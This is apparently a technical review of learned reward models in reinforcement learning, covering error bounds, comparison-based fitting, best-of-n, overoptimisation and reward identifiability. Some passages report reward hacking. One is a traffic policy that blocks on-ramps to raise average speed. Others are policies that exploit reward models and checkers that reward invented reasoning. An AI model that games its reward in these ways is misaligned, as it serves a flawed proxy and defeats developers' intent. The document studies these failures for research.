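# Robustness and error bounds of learned reward models in reinforcement learning

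## What a learned reward model is and what counts as its error

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule by which a system picks its actions, to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In chess, the reward can simply be one for a win and zero for a loss. Nobody can fully specify what makes an answer helpful or a drive considerate, so developers estimate the reward from people's comparisons of two outputs, their ratings, or demonstrations by an expert. The function fitted to this data is called a learned reward model, and it serves as a proxy for what people want while the policy trains.

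R is the intended reward, the function that expresses what people want, and nobody observes it directly. R̂ is the learned reward, also called the proxy reward, and the policy trains on its scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference R − R̂ on a given output the proxy gap. Combining these differences into a single error for R̂ requires choosing which outputs to average over, and much of the theory depends on that choice.

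The most familiar use of learned reward models is in chat assistants, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Learned rewards also help language models to reason. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) covers their use in guiding a model while it answers, selecting synthetic training data and scoring outputs during reinforcement learning. Agents that write code, operate software tools or control robots face the same difficulty over longer sequences of actions.

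When a program can check the result, developers don't need a learned reward model. Unit tests can score code, and a checker can compare a mathematical answer with the known one. Such a reward is not learned from comparisons, so it lacks the estimation error of a learned reward, but it can still miss what the developers intended. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker looking only at the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Learned rewards cover tone, helpfulness and other qualities for which no such program exists, but their error is spread over the whole space of outputs and is much harder to inspect.

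### States, actions and return

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step t the system is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on those two. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work with the normalised return,

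J(π,R) = (1−γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ) ],

where the sum starts at t = 0 and the expectation runs over everything that can happen while the policy acts. The factor (1−γ) makes the weights on the time steps add up to one. With γ = 0.9 the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, so a policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1, and a policy that earns 1 at the start and nothing afterwards has a return of 0.1. Some works, including Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, leave the factor out, which makes every return and every loss ten times as large at this value of γ.

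The same weights can be collected by place instead of by time. The occupancy measure of a policy,

μ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ=s, aₜ=a} ],

is the discounted share of its time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. The symbol 1{…} equals one when the condition in the brackets holds and zero otherwise. At every time step exactly one pair of state and action meets the condition, so multiplying the occupancy measure by R(s,a) and summing over all pairs recovers the return:

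J(π,R) = Σ μ_π(s,a) R(s,a) = E_μπ[R].

A policy's return is thus the average reward over the places it visits, weighted by how much it visits them. The same holds for R̂, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

J(π,R̂) − J(π,R) = E_μπ[R̂ − R].

The learned reward R̂ overestimates a policy's average reward by the average error of R̂ on the states and actions that policy visits. Errors on states and actions the policy never visits do not affect this overestimate. Changing the policy can change the average error even if R̂ stays the same.

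A chatbot that answers a single prompt is the one-step case. The prompt x is the state, the whole response y is the action, and the episode then ends, so γ has no effect. The return is the average of R(x,y) over prompts and the policy's responses to them. An agent that takes many turns needs the full multi-step formulation, because each action affects which states come next.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

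Training starts from a base policy π0, which for a chat assistant is usually a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. The base policy produces a pair of responses to each prompt, and a person or an AI model picks the better one. M is the number of comparisons collected. Developers can collect far more comparisons with AI judges, but the learned reward then approximates another model's approximation of human values. Wang and colleagues warn that the learned reward inherits the judge's blind spots and its biases about language.

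Developers next fit R̂ to the comparisons. R̂ is normally a language model with its output layer replaced so that it maps a prompt and a response to one number. Fitting adjusts its parameters until the preferred responses tend to score higher than the rejected ones. Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards.

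In the last stage the policy generates responses, R̂ scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

maximise E[R̂(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π0),

where KL is a measure of movement defined below and β sets its price. This problem has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, restate: the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π0(y|x)·exp(R̂(x,y)/β). Suppose the base policy gives two responses equal probability and their learned rewards differ by 1. At β = 0.5 the better-scoring response becomes about seven times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Training a real language model only approximates this solution, but the formula makes plain how steeply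 a small β magnifies small differences in score, including differences that are mistakes.

### Regret and distance from the base policy

Regret is the intended reward lost by using a policy instead of the best one:

regret(π) = max J(π′,R) − J(π,R),

with the maximum taken over all policies π′. If the best policy would earn 0.8 and the trained policy earns 0.6, the regret is 0.2. Some results compare two arbitrary policies instead, and then regret is the difference between their intended returns.

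The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far an optimised policy has moved from the base policy. For a given prompt it is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, taken over the optimised policy's responses:

KL(π‖π0) = E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) ].

If a base policy chooses between two responses with equal probability and an optimised policy picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9·log(1.8) + 0.1·log(0.2), or about 0.37, with natural logarithms.

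The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself in place of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π0) = E_π[ π(y|x) / π0(y|x) − 1 ].

For the same two policies, the chi-squared divergence is 0.64. Suppose instead that a response the base policy gives once in a thousand times rises to one in ten, while all other responses keep their relative proportions. The KL divergence is again about 0.37, but the chi-squared divergence is 9.8. Because a logarithm grows slowly, a KL penalty barely distinguishes a moderate change in common behaviour from a hundredfold increase in something rare, whereas the chi-squared divergences for the two shifts differ by a factor of about fifteen. Over many time steps, the same formulas can compare occupancy measures instead of response probabilities, and the two comparisons are identical when there is only one step.

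Best-of-n improves responses without further training. The base policy draws n responses to a prompt, R̂ scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. If F(y) is the probability that a fresh response from the base policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower, then best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the base policy has two equally likely responses, one good and one bad, and best-of-n returns the good one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 94% at n = 4.

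Much of the earlier literature gave the KL divergence of best-of-n as exactly log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is only an upper bound. In the two-response example at n = 4, the expression gives 0.64, but the true divergence is 0.46. As n grows, the expression rises without limit, while the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), its value for a policy that always gives the good response. The expression is nearly exact when each response is very improbable and n is small enough that repeated draws are rare. Long answers from a language model often meet these conditions, but short factual answers are less likely to.

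### Three sources of failure

A learned reward can lead a policy astray for three reasons, and the remedies for them differ.

One source of error is too little data. With finite M, the estimate R̂ depends on which comparisons were collected, and it varies most where comparisons are fewest. More comparisons help if they cover the right outputs. If the base policy produces a certain kind of response once in a thousand draws, a thousand comparisons of two responses each will contain it about twice, so a large dataset can hold almost no evidence about that kind of response.

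Another source of error is misspecification, meaning a wrong model of rewards or of people. People's choices may not follow the logistic rule, or may favour a confident tone over a correct answer. A single number may also fail to capture everything they care about. Wang and colleagues describe reward models as compressing truthfulness, tone and safety into one score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated one can score the same. More data of the same kind only makes the estimate settle more firmly on the wrong answer.

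The remaining source of error is that optimisation changes the policy. R̂ is fitted on responses from the base policy, but optimisation shifts the policy towards whatever scores highest, which may be behaviour the base policy rarely produced. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The intended reward is the negative of total commuting time. The proxy, which is hand-written in this case, is average speed, and it correlates well with short commutes under ordinary driving. A policy optimised for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The intended reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so no check on ordinary driving data would have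 exposed the fault. Laidlaw and colleagues reserve the term reward hacking for cases where a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less intended reward than the base policy.

These three problems make one another worse. A shift in the policy does harm only where R̂ is wrong, and R̂ is most likely to be wrong where data are thin or the model is misspecified. But thin data call for more labels, misspecification calls for a better model of people, and policy shift calls for a tighter limit on the policy. A guarantee against one problem may give no protection against the others.

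### Why held-out error, distance and regret come apart

The obvious way to test a reward model is to hold out some comparisons and count how often R̂ ranks them correctly. Another is to compute a distance between the functions R̂ and R. Neither result determines the regret of a policy trained on R̂, as an example with three responses to one prompt shows. The intended rewards of responses A, B and C are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the base policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. The table compares three learned rewards. It assumes noiseless labels, uses Euclidean distance, and gives the regret of a policy that maximises R̂ with no penalty.

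| Learned reward for A, B, C | Held-out comparisons ranked wrongly | Distance from R | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 1 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 6, 4, 0 | 0% | 6.5 | 0 |
| 0.49, 0.51, 0 | 99.6% | 0.16 | 0.2 |

The learned reward in the top row passes almost any held-out test but produces the worst possible policy, one that always answers C. The one in the bottom row is closest to R and fails nearly every comparison, yet its policy loses only a third as much reward under R. In the middle row, R̂ is ten times R, which changes no ranking. Skalse and colleagues use two similar cases to show that the distance between reward functions does not determine how similarly they order policies. R and any positive multiple of it order all policies identically, however far apart they are, while a very small reward function and its negative are close together but order policies in opposite ways. They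 object to relying on a test set because it certifies R̂ on one distribution of data, and optimising R̂ changes that distribution.

Unlike the other two figures, regret also depends on how hard the policy is optimised. With the top row's reward, best-of-n at n = 4 almost never samples C and has a regret of about 0.015, an improvement on the base policy's 0.10. At n = 1,000 it returns C 63% of the time and the regret is 0.38. This is overoptimisation, the stage at which the learned reward still rises but the intended reward falls. The example is contrived, but the danger can be proved more generally. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs problems in which the regret of best-of-n is at least about 0.17·√n times the reward model's error, so quadrupling n doubles this lower bound for the same error.

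Instead of using either proxy for quality, one could train a policy on R̂ and measure its intended reward directly. This takes a lot of compute, and one cannot tell from a bad result whether the reward model or the policy training was at fault. It also requires access to R. When R is unavailable, experimenters can use a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for R while a smaller one serves as R̂. In the chatbot experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, optimising a policy against the small model without restraint lowered the gold score from 16.4 under the base policy to 9.2. They did not train a policy on the gold model for comparison, because they found that with enough optimisation a policy could exploit the gold model too.

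## Estimating a reward function from comparisons

When a person compares two responses, the label records which one they preferred but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model links that choice to the rewards. For a prompt s and two responses a₁ and a₀,

P(a₁ beats a₀ | s) = σ( R(s,a₁) − R(s,a₀) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Responses with equal rewards each win half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, the better response has a 73% chance of winning, and if they differ by 5, it has a 99.3% chance. The formula depends only on this difference, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the probabilities. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore do not show whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another. A chatbot does not need to know this, because it only chooses among answers to the prompt it has. The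 bounds below assume that there is no misspecification and that people's choices follow this formula.

### Maximum-likelihood fitting

Theorists usually start by assuming that the reward is linear. They represent each prompt s and response a by a vector φ(s,a) of d known features, and assume the intended reward is R(s,a) = θ*·φ(s,a), where θ* is an unknown vector of weights. In a language model, the features can be the activations that feed into the last layer.

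To estimate the weights, take the features of the preferred response in comparison i, subtract those of the rejected one, and call the result zᵢ. A candidate θ gives the observed choice a probability of σ(θ·zᵢ). The likelihood of the dataset is the product of these probabilities over all M comparisons, and the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the candidate that makes this product largest. In practice, developers minimise the average negative logarithm,

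ℓ(θ) = −(1/M) Σᵢ log σ(θ·zᵢ).

For each comparison, gradient descent on ℓ moves θ in the direction zᵢ in proportion to 1 − σ(θ·zᵢ), the probability that the current weights give to the choice the person did not make. This factor is 0.05 for a comparison that the weights already predict with 95% confidence and 0.95 for one that they get wrong with the same confidence. The fit converges where the contributions from all comparisons cancel. Because ℓ is convex, any such point is a global minimum.

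Suppose annotators compare the same two responses 100 times and response A wins 73 times. The estimated reward difference is log(73/27), or about 0.99, with a standard error of about 0.23. If A wins all 100 comparisons, there is no finite estimate, because a larger difference always makes the data more likely. More generally, as Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) explain in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, a finite estimate exists only if no single set of weights ranks every comparison correctly. Such a set is more likely to exist when there are more features or larger rewards. Theorists often avoid the problem by allowing only weight vectors up to some maximum length B.

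For a chat assistant, a language model takes the place of θ·φ, and its replaced output layer, called a scalar head, turns the last activations into R̂(s,a). Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual loss, which has the same form as before:

−(1/M) Σᵢ log σ( R̂(preferred response) − R̂(rejected response) ).

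Each training step runs the network on both responses, subtracts one score from the other and adjusts the weights. The adjusted weights usually include those that compute the features, so φ changes during training.

### An error bound for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of θ̂ in the linear case. Their Lemma 3.1 holds for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ:

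‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (κ²M) + λB² ), in the norm of Σ_D + λI.

On the right, d is the number of features, M the number of comparisons, B the maximum length of the weight vector and C a universal constant. The constant κ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. (Zhu and colleagues call it γ, but here γ is the discount factor.) The analyst chooses λ, a small number that makes the norm positive in every direction. If the λ term is negligible, quadrupling M halves the bound.

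The left side measures the error θ̂ − θ* in a matrix norm, where the length of a vector v in the norm of a matrix Σ is √(vᵀΣv). Here Σ_D = (1/M) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ is the covariance of the feature differences in the data, and I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0, the squared error in this norm is the average of ((θ̂ − θ*)·zᵢ)² over the dataset, which is the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences on the pairs that people compared.

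The proof bounds the error using the gradient and curvature of the loss ℓ. With infinite data, the gradient at θ* would be zero, but randomness in the labels gives it a size of order √(d/M). The curvature of ℓ in the norm of Σ_D is at least κ. The distance from θ* to the minimum is therefore at most roughly the size of the gradient divided by κ, which is √(d/M)/κ.

Because of this norm, the bound gives little information about directions in which the compared responses rarely differ. Suppose one feature counts invented quotations. If only one pair in a thousand differs in this feature, by a single quotation, and the feature varies independently of the others, the bound on its weight is about 32 times (√1000) as loose as for a feature that differs by one in every pair. If no pair differs in it, that entry of every zᵢ is zero, and ℓ does not depend on the weight θ gives it. The λ term keeps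 the inequality valid, but the bound on that weight's error never falls below C·B, however large M is. The assumption that θ* has length at most B already gave a comparable guarantee without any data. A policy can still change how often it invents quotations, and Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which maximising R̂ loses intended reward at every M.

When each response has a separate score, one can picture the same condition as a graph, with a dot for each response and a line between each pair of compared responses. If the dots fall into two unconnected groups, raising every score in one group by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data cannot rank responses across groups. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) builds on a result by Pukdee and colleagues in which the number of comparisons needed for a correct ranking depends on the connectivity of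 the comparisons and the margin in reward between the responses.

### The cost of near-certain comparisons

The curvature constant is

κ = 1 / (2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)),

where L is the maximum length of a feature difference, so that LB is the largest possible difference in reward. This is the slope of σ at that difference. The table gives its value for four ranges, and the last two columns take LB = 1 as the baseline.

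| Largest reward difference, LB | Chance that the better response wins | κ | Error bound | Comparisons needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 4.4 | 19 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 30 | 870 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 4,300 | 19 million |

Zhu and colleagues state the lemma with LB but define L as the maximum length of a single feature vector. Two such vectors can differ by as much as 2L, so the proof uses 2LB. Under their definition of L, features and weights with LB = 5 belong in the bottom row.

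The bound gets worse because a near-certain comparison carries little information about the size of the reward difference. A response that wins 99% of the time has a reward advantage of 4.6, and one that wins 99.9% of the time has an advantage of 6.9. Annotators would have to label hundreds of pairs to tell these two cases apart. When two responses are almost evenly matched, the same change of 0.9 percentage points corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.04.

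These figures are worst cases because the lemma treats every comparison as if it were the most lopsided one possible. It also doesn't account for the lower label noise in lopsided comparisons. For a single pair compared M times, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(κM), which grows 5.4-fold, not 30-fold, as the difference rises from 1 to 5. But at a difference of 5, about half of all datasets of 100 comparisons contain no win for the weaker response, so they give no finite estimate.

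The rate at which the error grows with B depends on how often the data include pairs with similar rewards. Chardon and colleagues measure error by the excess logistic loss on new data. For light-tailed features in general, guarantees include a factor exponential in B, and some exponential dependence is unavoidable. For Gaussian features the dependence is only polynomial, because pairs with similar rewards still occur when B is large. With B = 5 and standard Gaussian feature differences, about 16% of pairs differ in reward by less than 1. Chardon and colleagues also note that larger rewards make the direction of θ* easier to estimate and its length harder. A model fitted to such data may rank responses well and still be overconfident about the probabilities.

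A bound on the error in predicted probabilities does not need κ. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that the squared error, summed over the training pairs, is at most log(N/δ) with probability 1 − δ, where N measures the size of the class of preference models. Converting probabilities back into rewards reintroduces the exponential factor. In *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025), the conversion factor is 3 + exp(LB), or about 151 for reward differences of up to 5. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor is a small constant, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) obtains a bound on the error in reward differences that is also proportional to log(N/δ).

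Developers can avoid needing a number of comparisons exponential in the reward range, R_max, by choosing better pairs. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies online training, in which annotators label new responses as the policy improves. If one response in each pair comes from a much weaker base policy, the improved policy wins almost every time and the labels provide little information. The paper's algorithm periodically replaces the weaker opponent with the latest trained policy. It reaches a regret of ε with on the order of d·R_max⁷·log(N/δ)/ε² comparisons, the first such bound that is polynomial in R_max. The bound applies to the policy's regret, not the error of θ̂, and the proof assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features.

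R_max⁷ still grows quickly. Ignoring constants, it is about 78,000 when R_max is 5, compared with 22,000 for exp(2R_max), the form the exponential takes when κ is squared. When R_max is 10, the polynomial is much smaller than the exponential, at 10 million compared with 485 million. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate over the base policy after three rounds was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the base policy.

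Another solution is to record how long people take to decide as well as what they choose. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) models a decision as a random walk that drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward difference r and stops at one of two barriers, one for each option. In the paper's units, the better option wins with probability σ(2r), and the average decision time is tanh(r)/r. Between r = 3 and r = 5, the winning probability rises only from 99.75% to 99.995%, but the average time falls from 0.33 to 0.20. For linear rewards, the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the size of the reward when only choices are used, but polynomially when decision times are added. The experiments used synthetic data and preferences over images. With long texts, the measured time would also include reading time, which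 depends on the text.

### Rankings, ratings and whole trajectories

Annotators can also rank K responses to a prompt. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as repeated choice: the person picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. If the responses in ranked order are a₁ to a_K, the probability of the ranking is

∏ₖ exp(R(s,aₖ)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(R(s,aⱼ)).

For three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the correct order has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%. With K = 2, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

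Developers can maximise this likelihood directly, or split each ranking into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and use the pairwise loss, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge and that the full likelihood has lower variance in large samples. Splitting treats the pairs as separate judgements, which *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes as discarding the ranking's joint structure. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine items than of four. However, Zhu and colleagues' finite-sample error bounds are larger for the full likelihood, with an extra factor of K² that they attribute to a loose analysis. Longer rankings are also more demanding for annotators, as the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025)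 notes.

With numerical ratings, one can similarly fit R̂ to the ratings themselves or to differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods when each rating contains an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt, such as a harsh grader's deduction from every answer to it. Taking differences cancels this term but can raise the variance of the estimate, because responses to the same prompt may have similar features, which leaves little variation to learn from. For linear rewards, neither method is always better. For a finite class of reward functions, part of both error bounds shrinks only with the number of distinct prompts, so collecting more responses per prompt does not reduce that part.

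People often compare whole trajectories when judging agents. The choice probability then depends on the difference between the summed rewards, and zᵢ becomes the difference between summed features. This makes each label less informative about any single step. If searching a database and opening a file always occur together, the comparisons can determine their combined reward but not how much each contributes. Long trajectories also widen the range of rewards. A difference of 0.5 per step adds up to 5 over ten steps, which puts κ in the third row of the table. Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to this case, but their printed constant omits the exponential exp(2HLB), which grows with the number of steps H.

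### What changes with neural networks

The linear bound relies on fixed features. When Zhu and colleagues allow a nonlinear reward, the bound gains a term proportional to how strongly the reward curves as the parameters change. This term does not shrink as M grows, and they left removing it as an open problem. The term reflects a limitation of the proof, which does not establish that the estimate fails to converge.

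Other analyses give up on the parameters and bound the loss. In Ackermann and colleagues' theorem, applied to responses from the policy that produced the training pairs, the fitted network's expected loss exceeds that of the best network in its class by at most

4·𝓡_M + C_l·√( 2 log(2/δ) / M ).

C_l is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and 𝓡_M is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks in the class can fit random labels. The bound approaches zero as the amount of data grows if the weights stay within a fixed limit. But the best network in the class may not equal R, and it is best only for that distribution of responses.

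*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for the error that remains because a network can only approximate R. Its bound on the squared reward error contains a term that falls as M to the power −b/(D+2b), where D is the dimension of the network's input and b measures how smooth the reward is. With b = 2, halving this term takes 128 times as many comparisons when D = 10, and about 4.5 quadrillion times as many when D = 100. Language model inputs have thousands of dimensions, so for them the bound is of no practical use unless the reward depends on a far simpler structure.

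Clear preferences made κ worse, but they help in this analysis because choosing the best response depends on the order of the responses, while the parameter bound concerns the size of the gaps between them. Luo and colleagues convert a squared error of 0.001 into a regret of order 0.1 when preferences may be arbitrarily close, and of order 0.001 in the limit where the best response always wins by a clear margin. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, for a fixed model class and under its assumptions, expected regret falls exponentially with the number of labelled examples, so the sample needed to reach a regret of ε grows only as log(1/ε). The constants depend on the class, so the theorem does not determine how many comparisons a particular chatbot needs.

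### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration shows what an expert did but contains no rejected alternative. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, treats the expert's action as the winner of a contest against every other available action. In one version that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(θ*·φ(s,a)). Here θ*·φ(s,a) stands for the total reward that follows if the expert takes that action and then acts optimally, which equals R(s,a) only when the task has a single step. The maximum-likelihood estimate satisfies

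‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √( |A|²(d + log(1/δ)) / (κ_A²M) + λB² ), in the norm of Σ_D + λI.

M is now the number of demonstrated actions, |A| is the number of available actions, and κ_A = exp(−4LB)/2. Σ_D averages over all pairs of actions available in the states the expert visited, so the contrasts no longer depend on which pairs someone chose to label. However, the main term gains a factor of |A|, which makes it ten times as large when there are ten actions. If an action is a whole written response, |A| is so large that the bound is useless. The same happens when the expert chooses among whole trajectories, since two options at each of ten steps already give 1,024 trajectories.

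For linear rewards, a newer result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives an error that falls as 1/M, where M is the number of expert trajectories, as reported in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026). The error is the excess KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and those that the fitted reward predicts. Near the correct weights, the KL divergence grows with the square of the parameter error, so this rate corresponds to the familiar 1/√M for the weights. Zhou and colleagues prove a similar rate for a method that learns a reward and a policy together, with penalties on both. Their guarantee covers how closely the policy imitates the expert under the penalised objective, but it does not bound the distance between R̂ and R.

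## What more data cannot settle

Two problems with learned rewards would remain even with unlimited data. Several reward functions may fit the data equally well, and the formula that connects what people want to what they choose may be wrong.

### Rewards that order policies alike

Much of the ambiguity is harmless, because many different reward functions rank all policies in the same order. A full description of this ambiguity needs a reward that also depends on the next state s′, written R(s,a,s′). Three kinds of change to the reward do not affect the order of policies.

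Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Potential shaping assigns each state a potential Φ(s) and changes the reward to R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The agent gains a state's potential, discounted by one step, when it enters the state and loses that potential when it leaves. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

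S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. If an action leads to two states equally often, rewards of 1 and 1 are equivalent to rewards of 3 and −1.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards order all policies alike exactly when some combination of these changes turns one into the other. The theorem assumes a fixed discount factor and fixed dynamics (the probabilities that actions lead to each next state). A reward function for 10 states and 4 actions consists of 400 numbers, but only 30 dimensions of it affect how policies compare, because the occupancy measures of policies differ in only 30 dimensions. One of those is the overall scale.

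*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates shaping with three states. An agent starts at s₀ and can reach the final state s₂ directly or through s₁. The table adds numbers to this example, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of −10 at s₁ and 0 elsewhere. The returns omit the factor (1−γ), which affects both routes equally.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
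|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₂ | 1 | 1 |
| s₀ to s₁ | 0 | −9 |
| s₁ to s₂ | 2 | 12 |
| Return through s₁ at γ = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Return through s₁ at γ = 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

At γ = 0.9 the two rewards are interchangeable, and the detour's return is 0.8 higher than the direct route's under both. At γ = 0.8 the detour still has the higher return under the original reward, but the direct route has the higher return under the shaped reward.

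### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ambiguity left after unlimited data depends on what people are asked to compare. If they compare stretches of behaviour of any length, down to a single step, and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, their choices determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Comparisons of only complete episodes cannot rule out potential shaping. The constant that chatbot comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt is potential shaping in a one-step episode.

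These results depend on people making mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the size of a reward difference can be inferred from how often a person makes mistakes, so if the person never errs, only the order can be learned. Suppose such a person ranks outcome X above Y and Y above Z. Rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 3, 1 and 0. Now suppose an agent must choose between a certain Y and an even chance of X or Z. Under the first set of rewards the gamble is worth 0.75, so the agent should take Y. Under the second it is worth 1.5, so the agent should take the gamble. Error-free comparisons between definite outcomes cannot determine which set is correct, however many are collected.

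Demonstrations by a noisy expert, who takes better actions more often, cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. If the expert always acts optimally, the data rule out far fewer rewards, because any reward that makes the same actions optimal fits equally well.

### When the environment changes

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives an example of ambiguity that stays hidden until deployment. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent learns the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A at first, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least. A single comparison of B with C could have exposed the error, but demonstrations by an optimal expert could not, because the expert would always have gone to A.

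The three transformations are safer than this because they preserve the whole ordering of policies, not just which policies are optimal. But they do so only for the dynamics and discount factor used to define them.

| Change to the reward | Same environment | New dynamics | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Same order | Same order | Same order |
| Potential shaping | Same order | Same order | Order can change |
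| S′-redistribution | Same order | Order can change | Same order |
| Any change that keeps the optimal actions optimal | Same optimal policies | Optimum can change | Optimum can change |

Skalse and Abate show the danger of S′-redistribution on a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these rightward moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal. Both reverse the signs for leftward moves and give 0 for moving straight up or down. The two are equivalent on the slippery grid, since trying to go right earns 1 on average under either. Without the slipping, the diagonal moves never happen, and the second reward function favors going left.

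Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the dynamics change, a reward that fits the original data perfectly can have any expected value under the new dynamics. The result requires a reward that depends on the next state, so a reward model that scores an agent's command by its output is vulnerable. S′-redistribution cannot alter a model that scores only the command and the situation in which the agent gave it. Data from several environments also help, because a reward has to fit all of them at once.

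### Wrong models of behaviour

So far, this report has assumed that people fit the learning algorithm's model of them. Inverse reinforcement learning usually uses one of three models. An optimal person takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses by the exponential rule from Zhu and colleagues' analysis of demonstrations, with an added factor k in the exponent that sets how strongly they favour better actions. An entropy-maximising person maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness, and accounts for their own future randomness when planning.

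None of these models describes real people accurately, so it matters how much inaccuracy each can tolerate. If the learned reward has to order all policies correctly, they can tolerate almost none. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of k. The entropy model likewise tolerates only a wrong weight on the bonus, and the optimal model tolerates no error. Both of the tolerated errors only rescale the reward.

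It is much easier to learn a reward that only has to have the right optimal policies. An algorithm that assumes the Boltzmann model can do this as long as people take every action sometimes and the best action most often. Someone who picks the best of three actions 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time, whatever is at stake, is far from Boltzmann-rational. The algorithm would still learn which action is best for that person, though not how much better it is than the others.

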